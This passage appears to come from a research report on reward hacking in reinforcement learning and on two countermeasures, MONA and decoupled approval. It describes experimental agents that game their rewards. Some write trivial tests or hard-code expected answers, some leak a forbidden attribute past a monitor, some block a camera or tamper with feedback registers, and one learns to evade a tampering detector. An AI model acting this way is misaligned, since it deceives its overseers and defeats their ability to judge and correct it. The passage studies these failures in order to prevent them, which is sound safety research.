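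### Exploiting step scores

Scoring individual steps can give a model new ways to earn reward without doing the task. Suppose a reward model gives 0.9 to every acceptable step and training adds up the scores. Ten steps earn 9 and twenty earn 18, so the model earns more by padding its answer. The survey *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a remedy that rewards the change in score from one step to the next and caps large changes. If every step scores 0.9, the changes are zero, so padding earns nothing.

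In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), researchers trained a model to evaluate answers and gave it a process reward when its criticisms resembled human ones. Late in training, the model began repeating the same criticisms. The process reward rose while the reward for reaching the right verdict fell. In response, the researchers instructed the program that compared the criticisms to check for repetition first.

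Simple rules can fail in a similar way. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a model that answered questions by searching could earn separate points for searching, citing sources and using the right format. Its training score stayed at about 0.50 while the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. Allowing longer outputs did not fix the problem, because the model could still earn those points without answering correctly.

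Learned step scores are especially vulnerable because reward models make systematic errors. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy trained directly on these scores can exploit the errors without reasoning better. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) exposes weaknesses in step-level reward models by altering solutions and by searching for inputs that score too highly. It also proposes tracking the reward model's scores and the share of correct answers during ordinary training. If the scores rise but accuracy doesn't, the policy is probably exploiting the reward model.

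Programmed checks avoid some of these problems. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) checks whether each operation in a program meets its declared specification, without human labels or a learned judge. Such a check could confirm that a calendar search returned a date, but not that the date suits the user.

### Why DeepSeek chose outcome rewards

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried learned step scores while developing its reasoning model and explains in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) why it abandoned them. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may be unreliable and human labelling is hard to scale. Finally, DeepSeek considers reward hacking inevitable once a learned model scores the steps, and retraining that model takes extra computing power.

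For maths and programming, DeepSeek used rules instead. A program checked the final answer or ran the code against tests, and another rule rewarded the correct format. During this training, an early version of the model improved from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The finished model solved 97.3 per cent of MATH-500, a test set taken from the problems Lightman and colleagues had held out. These results show that outcome rewards can be enough for problems with checkable answers, but not that they beat step labels, because the models differed in many other ways.

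DeepSeek's concern about reward hacking applies to learned judges of any granularity. In maths and programming, it avoided using learned models to judge outcomes as well as steps. It used reward models for more general requests, where no rule could check the answer. It trained the helpfulness model on comparisons made by another language model, not by people, and used it to judge only the final summary. The safety model judged the entire response, including the reasoning. In the final stage of training, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. It also notes that its own failures do not prove that step scores can't work.

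Huang and colleagues similarly conclude that outcome rewards make training more stable. They find that step rewards give more detailed guidance but help less in creative writing than in logical tasks such as coding. They also find that many reward models score intermediate steps too highly.

### Tasks that last for hours

The solutions people labelled in the GSM8K experiment had about six steps each. In Fan and Liu's experiments, WebShop attempts last up to 30 steps and ALFWorld attempts up to 50. By comparison, an agent that works for five hours and acts every 30 seconds takes 600 steps.

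If a person needs 20 seconds to label each step, labelling a 600-step attempt takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. Even a collection as large as PRM800K would cover only about 1,300 such attempts. Marking every step after the first major mistake as incorrect also works badly for long tasks. If the agent makes a mistake at step 40 and repairs it at step 60, this rule still marks the remaining 540 steps as incorrect. The rules in *VersaPRM* suit long tasks better because they allow a good step to correct an earlier mistake.

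A person may also be unable to tell whether a step was right. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that it is often unclear whether an agent's action was correct, and that researchers have to estimate this from the outcome. Someone who sees an agent delete an old file at step 12 may not know until step 300 whether another program needed it.

Judging a finished trajectory requires only one verdict, but the reviewer still has to read it. DeepSeek let its model write up to 65,536 tokens per answer during training, roughly 49,000 words, which would take more than three hours to read at 250 words a minute. A busy reviewer would probably look only at the final product or a summary, so the judgement would cover much less than the whole trajectory.

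Automatic methods save human time but have their own problems with long tasks:

- With the settings that Wang and colleagues used, a language model would have to give 14,400 verdicts on eight attempts of 600 steps. On computer tasks, it sees a summary of earlier actions and the two latest screenshots, so it could miss a mistake that depends on a detail from hours before.
- Estimating step scores from continuations means finishing the task again from every step. With eight continuations per step and an average of two and a half hours left to run, scoring one attempt would take about 12,000 hours of agent time.
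- Comparing steps in the same situation becomes harder as attempts diverge. ProGPO depends on states recurring within a batch, so its progress credit may not fill the gaps either.
- A programmed check of the outcome can remain cheap however long the task lasts. But it gives one result for 600 steps, and someone has to write the check.

Judging segments could reduce the work. Li and colleagues group steps in which the environment's state is the same or very similar, and attach feedback to the group instead of to every action. If a five-hour attempt contained 20 such groups, a person would make 20 judgements instead of 600. Li and colleagues tested this only with automatic feedback, so it is unclear whether people could judge the groups reliably without reading everything in between.

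## The case for approving each step before its results are known

Step-level feedback doesn't by itself stop an agent from manipulating its judge. If training adds up the scores across steps, a step can still earn credit for what it makes possible later, such as a more generous rating or an easier test. Some researchers therefore propose a stricter rule, in which a person judges how good each step looks before seeing its results, and training passes no credit back from later rewards. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step makes sense to the person judging it.

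### From approval-directed agents to MONA

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 work on comparing clips, described an early version of this idea in 2014. His approval-directed agent estimates how highly its overseer, the person responsible for it, would rate each possible action after long thought, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. At chess, it would play the moves that the overseer thinks are good, even if other moves would win. Christiano thought this loss of performance could be worth accepting because mistakes in the design would probably do less harm. An agent with a slightly wrong goal may hide the error from people who could correct it, whereas an agent with a careless overseer would just work carelessly.

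Researchers later discussed similar ideas as "process supervision", but the term's meaning drifted. David Lindner of Google DeepMind told the AI safety podcaster Daniel Filan that people now usually use it for training that rewards each step but still maximises the sum of those rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) gave the stricter version a new name, MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

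MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets undeserved reward through a plan that needs at least two steps, none of them sufficient alone. An example is blocking a security camera and then stealing something. Farquhar and colleagues expect such plans to be harder to detect than single bad actions, because there are more of them, early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones, and the agent may reach situations that no person has seen before.

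### The two objectives

At step i, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action that maximises the expected value of

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …

MONA drops every later reward and adds the overseer's approval:

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Although the optimisation is short-sighted, the approval term rᴬ accounts for the future effects the overseer expects.

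Suppose the email assistant is arranging a visit and can guess a date, ask its user which dates suit her, or flatter her so that she gives generous ratings later:

| Action | Immediate reward | User's approval | Later rewards the action would bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a date | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask for dates | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Flatter the user | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Without discounting, ordinary training on the immediate and later rewards favours flattery, with a total of 5. Myopic training without approval favours guessing, because it is the only action that earns an immediate reward. MONA favours asking, with a score of 3. It avoids flattery as long as the user sees no particular reason to approve of it, even if she doesn't recognise it as manipulation.

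In the blog post *MONA*, which shares the paper's short title, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe this as getting foresight from the reward instead of from the optimisation. Implementing this takes only a small change to a standard training program. After collecting trajectories, the program splits them into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each reward and then trains as usual.

Approval of a step must not depend on what the step led to. That rules out scoring a step by how often continuations from it succeed, because such scores make the reward depend on later results. But people can spend weeks evaluating a stored step, or commission research on its likely effects, as long as they don't look up what happened after it.

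### What each agent has reason to control

Farquhar and colleagues analyse the incentives with a causal influence diagram, looking as Everitt and Hutter did for paths from an action to a reward that counts. In ordinary training, the action at step i is connected to every later reward:

action i → state i → state i+1 → … → state j → reward j

State i here is the state that the action brings about. Under MONA, the only paths to anything that counts are

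action i → state i → immediate reward i

action i → state i → approval i

The theorem follows directly. When an ordinary agent chooses its action at step i, it has a reason to control every state and reward from that step to the end of the episode, whereas a MONA agent has a reason to control only the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. The MONA agent's action still affects later states, but what happens in them doesn't change the action's score.

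The theorem covers only what training rewards. A language model might still carry out a multi-step hack because of goals or habits it picked up elsewhere. The agent also still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the current step.

### Writing tests, then code

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments. Both kinds of agent received the same feedback in each environment, but only ordinary training passed credit back to earlier steps. Two environments used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash in episodes of two steps.

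In the coding environment, the agent first writes ten tests for a programming problem, each with an input and the output a correct program should give. It then writes a program, and its score is the share of those tests that the program passes. Another language model scores the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but its instructions don't mention whether the tests cover the whole problem. This second score counts a tenth as much as the program's score. The setup imitates situations where people rely on an agent to help evaluate its own work.

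The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and trained ten agents with each method from different random seeds. They told the model that it was a bad programmer because it otherwise did so well on these problems that it had too little room to improve.

After about 500 training steps, ordinary agents typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For example, one agent given a list-sorting problem tested only a list that was already in order and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. Ordinary agents did well on their own tests but badly on separate, high-quality ones. MONA agents scored lower on their own tests but higher on the separate ones.

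Filan asks why MONA agents don't write trivial tests too, since a trivial test can be correct. Lindner thinks the scoring model gave slightly higher scores to comprehensive tests, even though its instructions were only about correctness. Without that bias, he would expect the agents to keep whatever habits they started with, because nothing would push them towards trivial tests. The researchers didn't test this by rewarding correctness alone. The experiment is good evidence that MONA removes the pressure to write easy tests, but the quality of the tests also depends on the scoring model and the original model.

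Some agents also wrote programs that listed the expected answer to each test. This takes only one step, so MONA does not prevent it. The researchers discouraged it with a penalty for long programs.

### Loan decisions

In the loan environment, the agent summarises an invented loan application, then accepts or rejects it based only on the summary. In the data, the applicant's nationality always predicts the right answer, while their cash flow predicts it 70 per cent of the time. The agent isn't supposed to use nationality, and a monitoring model penalises any summary that mentions or hints at it. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1, so an agent that relies on cash flow averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

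The researchers trained five agents with each method. MONA agents reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality, and ordinary agents exceeded it. The monitor penalized both by less than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the ordinary agents' performance fell sharply and the MONA agents' did not. The ordinary agents had passed on the forbidden attribute without the monitor detecting it.

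In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so it rewarded mentions of nationality. The results hardly changed, which suggests the reward for the final decision caused the ordinary agents' behaviour.

MONA worked here even though nobody rewarded the summaries for being useful. According to Lindner, this was because each application contained only a handful of facts and the summaries could be any length, so the agent could repeat nearly everything. He expects MONA to do worse with long documents and short summaries, unless the judge also approves of including relevant information.

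### A camera that the agent can block

The gridworld environment allows longer episodes, of up to 50 steps. The agent's task is to push one of two boxes into a hole on a 4 × 4 board. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. Each box in the hole earns 1 point, and each step subtracts 0.01. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with one box, it can push both boxes into the hole. If the honest route takes 8 steps and this hack takes 20, the honest route earns 0.92 points and the hack earns 1.80.

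Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from how well a policy that pushes in only one box could be expected to do from each new position. Blocking the camera doesn't help such a policy, so the agent gets no extra approval for blocking it.

They first computed the best behaviour exactly, without a neural network. An agent that optimised one step at a time pushed in one box, while an agent with a long horizon blocked the camera. Agents trained with neural networks showed the same contrast, averaged over ten runs of each method. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the released data. The ordinary agents hacked the reward 91.5 per cent of the time and behaved as intended 7.7 per cent of the time. For the MONA agents, the rates were 0.0 and 99.9 per cent.

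Some of this difference could arise because MONA makes agents less likely to discover the hack. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also started from a network that always blocked the camera. MONA removed this behavior in about as many training steps as it took to teach a new agent the task. This agent was already using the hack when training began, so it must have stopped because the incentive changed.

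### How far ahead to optimise

A designer can also choose a horizon between one step and the whole episode. With M-step optimisation, the agent maximises

r(1) + γ r(2) + … + γᴹ⁻¹ r(M) + approval(M)

where step 1 is the current one. M = 1 gives MONA, and an M as long as the episode gives ordinary training. This differs from lowering the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a reward 50 steps away still counts for about half a per cent of its value, so a large enough reward could still matter. With M = 10, it counts for nothing.

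In the gridworld, agents with longer horizons tended to perform better but also to hack more. They began to block the camera once their horizon was long enough to include the payoff, and the length required depended on their starting position. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents with short horizons often failed at the task, but somewhat longer horizons made up for the errors. Lindner mentions that horizons of about 5 to 15 steps gave good behaviour without hacking. This range narrows as the approval gets worse, because the agent has to look further ahead to complete the task while the hack remains the same number of steps away.

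The safe range also depends on how complicated the hack is. In a version where the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, longer horizons remained safe. A designer won't know in advance how many steps the shortest hack takes, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend a conservative estimate.

Random errors are a fairly easy test, because human mistakes tend to follow patterns. Lindner agrees that a consistent bias would be more worrying if it favoured the first step of a hack, and considers this an open question.

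Looking further ahead doesn't always help either. Lindner gives an example with two routes:

| Route | Rewards in order | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | +1, −10, +100 | 1 | −9 | 91 |
| Lower | −1, +10, −100 | −1 | 9 | −91 |

An agent that optimises one step or all three takes the upper route, but an agent that optimises two steps takes the lower one. A short-sighted agent could stumble into a long hack in the same way, if the first step happens to look good. Farquhar and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, but the possibility prevents them from proving that a short horizon rules out long hacks.

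### How large a step should be

For a language model, a step could be anything from a click to an hour of work. MONA offers no protection within a step, so Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step small enough for a person to evaluate accurately. Each step should also be well below the size at which the agent could do unacceptable damage. That size might be a long stretch of work for a weak agent and a short one for a very capable agent, though nobody knows how short.

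Lindner suggests using the largest step in which the agent can't cause a catastrophe or start something people can't undo. For example, people might let an agent work for an hour and judge whether its approach is good, instead of letting it work for a day and judging the result. To find the largest safe step, they would have to study how the agent could do harm and test how well they can judge work of different lengths.

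Very small steps are also impractical because each one needs its own judgement. In a comment on the post by Farquhar and colleagues, Shah recommends grouping perhaps 100 clicks or similar actions into one step. For the five-hour task of 600 actions, that would mean six judgements instead of 600. But within each group, the agent could plan freely to make its work look good.

Shah would also let the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each step, such as the page that opens after a click. He considers this mostly safe and expects it to prevent many simple errors. Suppose an agent is booking a restaurant table and its overseer carelessly approves a click on the menu. The overseer can then approve going back and opening the booking page. Shah expects such an agent to be somewhat inefficient but not useless.

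### How the overseer decides what to approve

An overseer can predict the value of a step in several ways. In the most cautious version that Farquhar and colleagues describe, she asks whether the step would help her finish the task herself. This is safe but restrictive, because she can't approve a plan that she couldn't carry out.

Farquhar and colleagues expect that the overseer will often do better to predict how useful the step will be if the agent carries on from there. She then only has to understand the plan, which is usually easier than inventing or carrying it out. She could also ask the agent to explain itself, although this gives it another chance to mislead her.

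The overseer could delegate the prediction to experts or a prediction market, where people bet on the result. But traders are paid for correct predictions, whether or not they approve of the method. In the loan task, they might notice that a summary reveals the applicant's nationality, correctly predict a high score and not explain why. She would then reward the hack without knowing it. Approval based on simulated outcomes can fail similarly, and hacking returned when Farquhar and colleagues tested it.

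There is little evidence so far on learned approval. Heath trained one classifier to predict intended behaviour in the gridworld and another to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. The best agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to hack, so the result doesn't show that learned approval is safe. The method also needs examples of hacking to learn from, whereas MONA is meant for cases in which people can't recognise hacking.

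### What the agent gives up

In theory, MONA need not reduce performance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if the approval perfectly predicts the rewards that the best policy would collect afterwards. If the approval instead predicts what an ordinary expert would collect, MONA does at least as well as that expert. Suppose an expert usually guesses a date, for a reward of 2, but knows that asking would earn 10. A MONA agent will ask, even though an agent that copies the expert will usually guess. In both proofs, success is measured by the reward as written, including any flaws in it.

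An agent trained this way won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would find it difficult or impossible to learn a move like move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant.

Filan isn't sure move 37 illustrates the problem. The commentators were surprised but didn't dismiss it, and he thinks a top player might have valued it highly once it was played. Some opening moves that Go programs introduced would be harder to approve, because people saw their value only after playing perhaps ten moves further. He proposes training a Go program with approval from a strong amateur and measuring how far it surpasses its judge. Lindner expects MONA could go well beyond human level, because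 people can often recognise a good idea they wouldn't have had themselves. His example is judging students' research proposals.

The two language-model experiments offer some support. Performance improved in both by the researchers' own standard, so the agents did more than repeat what they already knew. But some of the feedback came from running code and from the recorded loan decisions rather than from a judge's opinion.

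Approval can also lose information if the judge sees too little. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that maximising step rewards is guaranteed to preserve the actions with the best final outcomes only if the step rewards and final outcomes rank actions in compatible ways. A score based only on the latest exchange may not meet this condition. If the supplier wrote last week that it closes on Fridays, a user who sees only today's draft might approve a Friday visit.

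It remains unclear how much performance MONA would sacrifice in real work. Farquhar and colleagues designed the environments to make hacking easy to produce and observe, and Lindner acknowledges that nobody would build a coding agent this way. The researchers also tried an auction game, where they expected ordinary training to teach two bidding agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this but went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA, so the experiment couldn't show whether MONA prevents collusion.

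Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, given its likely drawbacks. They recommended better monitoring instead, because people could still detect most reward hacking and correct it before it did serious harm. They made an exception where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable. For example, if an agent tasked with making money starts sending malicious software and a scanner catches it, ordinary training against the scanner could teach the agent to disguise the software. MONA gives the agent no reason to do so, because the disguise doesn't make the action look more useful to the overseer.

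### Manipulation within one step

A MONA agent still benefits from making its current action look better than it is. A chatbot that tells users what they want to hear can earn a high rating with a single answer. Training on ratings of single responses already works much like MONA, according to Lindner, and chatbots trained this way still flatter their users. Farquhar and colleagues consider this kind of reward hacking less dangerous because each step has limited effects, and easier to detect because the agent has fewer options.

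Filan describes a harder case, building on an objection that Richard Ngo raised in 2020. An overseer may correctly foresee that a step will lead to good results but not realise how. Suppose the email assistant proposes hiring an agency that arranges visits for a fee. Its user won't approve if she can't see how this would help, or if she realises that the agency will pester suppliers until they agree. But if she expects more visits and doesn't think about the pestering, she will reward the first step of a bad plan. Lindner thinks this is unlikely when people reason through the plan themselves, but agrees that a prediction market could lead to this mistake.

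MONA also doesn't help when a step raises its own score, such as an email that flatters the user who will rate it. Decoupled approval addresses this by asking people to judge actions that the agent doesn't take.

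## The case for judging actions the agent does not take

If the email assistant's user scores each action before the assistant carries it out, the action can't affect its own score, and she can block anything she scores too low. But she would have to keep up with the assistant at every step.

Decoupled approval, which Uesato and colleagues propose, still collects a judgement for each step but lets the agent continue without waiting for it. At each step, the program picks two actions independently. The agent carries out one, and the person judges the other. The action carried out may still distort the score, but the distorted score counts towards the judged action, which was picked independently, so tampering gains no advantage over other actions.

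### A decision process with corrupted feedback

To work out when this succeeds, Uesato and colleagues use a model from the REALab paper by Kumar and colleagues, the corrupt-feedback Markov decision process. It adds questions, answers and interference to an ordinary decision process. At each step:

1. The agent, in state s, takes an action a and submits a query k to the person.
2. The person answers with true feedback d = δ(s, k).
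3. The action leads to a new state s′, and the agent reads the score c(s′, k, d), which may differ from d. The function c describes the corruption.

In decoupled approval, each query is about an action, and δ(s, k) is how highly the person approves of taking action k in state s. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the agent always asks about the action it takes and the answer is its reward.

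If the corruption could take any form, no algorithm could learn reliably. A fault that turned every score into a 7, for example, would leave nothing to learn from. Uesato and colleagues therefore assume that corruption adds a fixed amount to every score the agent reads in a given state:

score read = δ(s, k) + shift(s′)

A button that adds 5 to the next rating fits this assumption. The shift can depend on what the agent did, because that determined the new state, but not on which action the agent asked about.

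### The algorithm line by line

The simpler of their two algorithms is a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy's numbers θ to make highly scored actions more likely:

1. Set the starting values of θ.
2. Observe the current state s.
3. Draw an action a from the policy, and separately draw a query k from the same policy.
4. Carry out a, which leads to state s′, and read the score for k, including any shift.
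5. Change θ by α × score × ∇ log π(k | s).
6. Go back to line 2.

Line 5 is COACH's update, with the query in place of the action taken. If line 3 used one draw for both the action and the query, this would be ordinary policy-gradient training on approval. Training is myopic, with γ = 0.

The shift depends on a, and the program drew a without regard to k. The average change to θ, leaving out α, therefore splits into two parts:

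average of [δ(s, k) × ∇ log π(k | s)] + (average shift) × (average of ∇ log π(k | s))

The part before the plus sign is what training would do with honest scores. The rest is zero, because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1:

average of ∇ log π(k | s) = Σ π(k | s) × ∇ log π(k | s) = Σ ∇π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0

Adding the same amount to every score pushes every action to become more likely at once, which is impossible, so on average the push has no effect. But when the agent asks about the action it takes, the amount added differs from one query to another and doesn't cancel.

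### Helping against tampering

Suppose the assistant can either help its user, which she values at 1, or tamper, which she values at 0. Tampering adds 5 to whatever score the assistant reads next. In ordinary training on approval, the assistant reads a score of 1 after helping and 5 after tampering, so the training favours tampering.

With decoupled approval, and a policy that currently gives each action a probability of one half, four combinations are equally likely:

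| Action carried out | Action the user judges | Score read |
|---|---|---|
| Help | Help | 1 |
| Help | Tamper | 0 |
| Tamper | Help | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 0 + 5 = 5 |

Questions about helping get an average score of 3.5, and questions about tampering get 2.5. If the assistant tampered 90 per cent of the time, the averages would be 5.5 and 4.5, so helping would still score higher by 1.

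Let θ be a single number that sets the probability of helping through the logistic function. When helping and tampering are equally likely, ∇ log π is +0.5 for helping and −0.5 for tampering. The average update under decoupled approval is (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 5) / 4 = 0.25, the same as with honest scores. The average update under ordinary training is (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 5) / 2 = −1, which makes tampering more likely.

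The shift cancels only on average. Whenever the program draws tampering twice, training reinforces tampering with a score of 5, and other draws must offset this. Large shifts therefore make learning noisier without changing its average direction.

### A hidden problem in Q-learning

Uesato and colleagues also adapted Q-learning and found that separate draws weren't enough. When there are no later rewards to count, Q-learning keeps a running average of the scores for each action, including scores from when the agent behaved differently.

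Suppose the assistant tampers 90 per cent of the time one week and 10 per cent the next, and its questions follow the same proportions. Most of its questions about tampering then come from the first week, when scores are inflated, and most of its questions about helping come from the second. Over the two weeks, tampering averages 4.1 and helping only 1.9, although helping scored 1 point higher within each week. The assistant's changing policy caused both the inflated scores and the questions about tampering; asking those questions did not raise the scores.

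The remedy is to scale each update in inverse proportion to the probability that the program asks about the action, so that actions it rarely asks about get larger updates. Uesato and colleagues tried this on a problem like the one above, with a shift of 10. They ran each method 100 times from random starting values. With the correction, the learned values favoured the good action more than 80 per cent of the time in 98 runs. This happened in 15 runs without the correction and in none with approval of the agent's own actions.

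They also compared the policy-gradient versions on 1,000 randomly generated problems with ten states and four actions each. A run counted as a success if the agent earned more than 80 per cent of the approver's true return. Decoupled approval succeeded on every problem, and approval of the agent's own actions succeeded on 35 per cent. The corruption in these problems fitted the assumption, so the result confirms the mathematics but doesn't test whether the assumption holds.

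### Apples and movable blocks

REALab, a harder test, is a simulated three-dimensional world in which feedback passes through physical objects that the agent can disturb. A register consists of two blocks, and the distance between them represents a number, such as the latest reward. The agent corrupts only the next reading if it knocks one block, but every later reading if it knocks the other.

In the main task, Unlock Door, the agent sees from the viewpoint of a figure that collects apples. Small apples in a large room are worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the figure stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the agent does best by gathering the small ones first.

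Uesato and colleagues first trained an agent on the true rewards, with no registers in between, and then used its estimates of each action's value in place of a human approver's judgments. An action's score was its estimated value minus the average for all available actions. This approver had no penalty for tampering, which imitates a judge who can't recognise it. The researchers counted an episode as tampered with if the true feedback and the register's reading ever differed by more than 10. They trained most agents from two random seeds and evaluated them over 5,000 episodes.

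| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training on rewards read from registers | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the agent's own actions, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval of the agent's own actions, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
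| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Training on true rewards, without registers | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row shows how often the blocks were disturbed by accident. An agent with nothing to gain from disturbing them still did so in 6 per cent of episodes, and the policy-gradient version of decoupled approval did so no more often.

Most of the fall in tampering came from switching to myopic approval. Decoupling reduced it by another 14 percentage points with Q-learning and 12 with policy gradients. The approval agents' tampering rates varied by less than 3 points between seeds, so these differences are probably real, although there were only two seeds. The difference in return between the two policy-gradient methods, 13.4 against 13.7, is too small to mean much.

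The agents' behaviour explains the pattern. An agent trained on approval of the actions it took gathered apples normally until it came close to a register. It then threw or carried the register, read an inflated score and went back to the apples. Because its training was myopic, it never went out of its way to tamper. Decoupling therefore matters most when chances to tamper lie on the way to the goal. The email assistant has such a chance whenever it writes to the person who rates it.

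In a second task, Seek-Avoid, decoupling made no visible difference to tampering. Standard training led to tampering in 68 per cent of episodes, but every approval agent, decoupled or not, tampered in only 1 to 3 per cent. For this task, the researchers had trained the approver to avoid tampering, using access to both the true and the corrupted rewards. Decoupling may therefore be unnecessary when the approver recognises tampering, at least in a simple task.

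### Penalising tampering directly

A more obvious remedy is to detect tampering and punish it. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise tampering from labelled examples. They then trained an agent with standard rewards minus a penalty that grew with the network's estimated probability of tampering, and ended the episode whenever that estimate passed 0.5.

In an earlier test on a tampering agent it had not seen, the detector caught every episode with tampering. But the agent that trained against the detector eventually learned to evade it. That agent tampered in 84 per cent of episodes, more than half of the time without triggering the detector, and its average return was only 1.2.

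The same detector helped an agent that was trained on true rewards and so had no incentive to tamper. It reduced accidental tampering from 6 to 2 per cent with little loss of return. Uesato and colleagues therefore recommend combining detectors with a method such as decoupled approval, so that training doesn't reward any tampering that the detector misses.

A designer can also keep the detector out of training and use it only to decide whether to release the finished agent. The detector then remains useful as a test, since training hasn't taught the agent to evade it. If the detector is part of training, alarms could fall either because the agent has stopped tampering or because it has learned to avoid detection, and the designer may not be able to tell which.

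### Actions that raise only their own score

Uesato and colleagues consider their assumption about corruption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandising actions, which raise the score only when the person is judging that action.

Suppose tampering adds 5 to the scores for tampering and nothing to the scores for helping. The assistant might, for instance, persuade its user that hiding complaints is a good idea, without making her any more generous about its other work. Questions about helping then always get a 1. Questions about tampering get a 5 if the assistant has just tampered and a 0 otherwise, so their average depends on how often it tampers:

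| How often the assistant tampers | Average score for helping | Average score for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.5 |

Training makes tampering rarer if the agent starts out tampering less than 20 per cent of the time, and more common if it starts above that. Decoupled approval still improves on ordinary training, under which every act of tampering would earn a 5, however rare tampering was. But the protection now depends on how the agent behaves at the start. Uesato and colleagues expect that a weaker guarantee could hold as long as tampering is unlikely enough at each step, though they haven't proved it. They suspect this is why their method worked in REALab, which doesn't strictly satisfy their assumption either.

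Decoupling protects a judgement from the effects of carrying out an action, but not from the effects of reading about it. If the assistant flatters its user in one email and she rates another, her extra generosity applies to whatever she is rating, so it doesn't favour flattery. But if she has to read a flattering draft to rate it, the draft can influence her even though the assistant never sends it. For a chatbot, whose actions are all text, there may be little difference between carrying out an action and having the user read about it.

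Corruption that replaces scores is less harmful than corruption that favours one action. Suppose tampering makes every score read 10, whatever the user thinks. If the assistant tampers half the time, helping averages 5.5 and tampering averages 5. Helping still scores higher, but the gap shrinks as tampering becomes more frequent and disappears if the assistant always tampers.

### What the person has to judge

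Decoupled approval requires more of people than live scoring does. A TAMER trainer watches what the agent does and reacts. With decoupled approval, the user sees the supplier's reply to the email the agent sent but has to judge a different email that was never sent, so she must imagine how the supplier would have answered. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this may make approval harder to give. She also can't learn from her mistakes, because she never sees what the unsent email would have led to.

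Larger actions are more natural to judge. A person can more easily say whether a robot should go to the kitchen than whether one of its motors should turn by two degrees. But an instruction for a larger action may start a long series of small movements, so the agent is more likely to find a way to tamper within a single, otherwise sensible action. Uesato and colleagues see this as a further reason for decoupling.

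Even a knowledgeable judge may give the wrong kind of approval. The simulated approver in REALab valued each action as though the agent would act almost perfectly afterwards. Ideally, approval would reflect what this agent is likely to do next. If the assistant is bad at following up on questions, a question to the supplier is worth less than the same question from a better assistant. Human judges would have to keep revising their scores as the agent improved, which Uesato and colleagues think people may find unnatural.

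The experiments also used far more feedback than people could provide. Most agents trained for roughly 100 million steps, with a judgement at each. At three seconds per judgement, that would take one person nine and a half years without a break. Many of the agents stopped improving well before the end. Uesato and colleagues also point to Deep TAMER and Deep COACH as evidence that agents can learn from minutes of human approval. But those systems were trained on judgements of what the agent had done, so they don't show that people can judge actions the agent did not take as quickly or as well.

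Rohin Shah, who later worked on MONA, reviewed the method in the Alignment Newsletter. He thinks it requires fairly little of the judge in one respect, because the user doesn't have to recognise tampering. If the assistant asks about rewriting the file that stores its ratings, she only needs to see that this wouldn't help her, and not reward it.

Shah's main reservation is about damage that people can't undo. REALab reset the blocks each episode, so an agent that disturbed them got a fresh start, but an assistant that overwrites its own reward program may never get one. Decoupled approval only keeps training from reinforcing tampering once the agent has tried it. That is enough when each attempt does little harm, but not when a single attempt is unacceptable. Shah adds that a more advanced agent that reasons about its incentives, instead of learning by trial and error, might never try tampering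 if it had nothing to gain.

With approval before execution, the user could refuse such an action. Under decoupled approval, nobody has approved the email that the assistant sends, so a designer would still need a separate safeguard against irreversible actions.

### Related tests with language models

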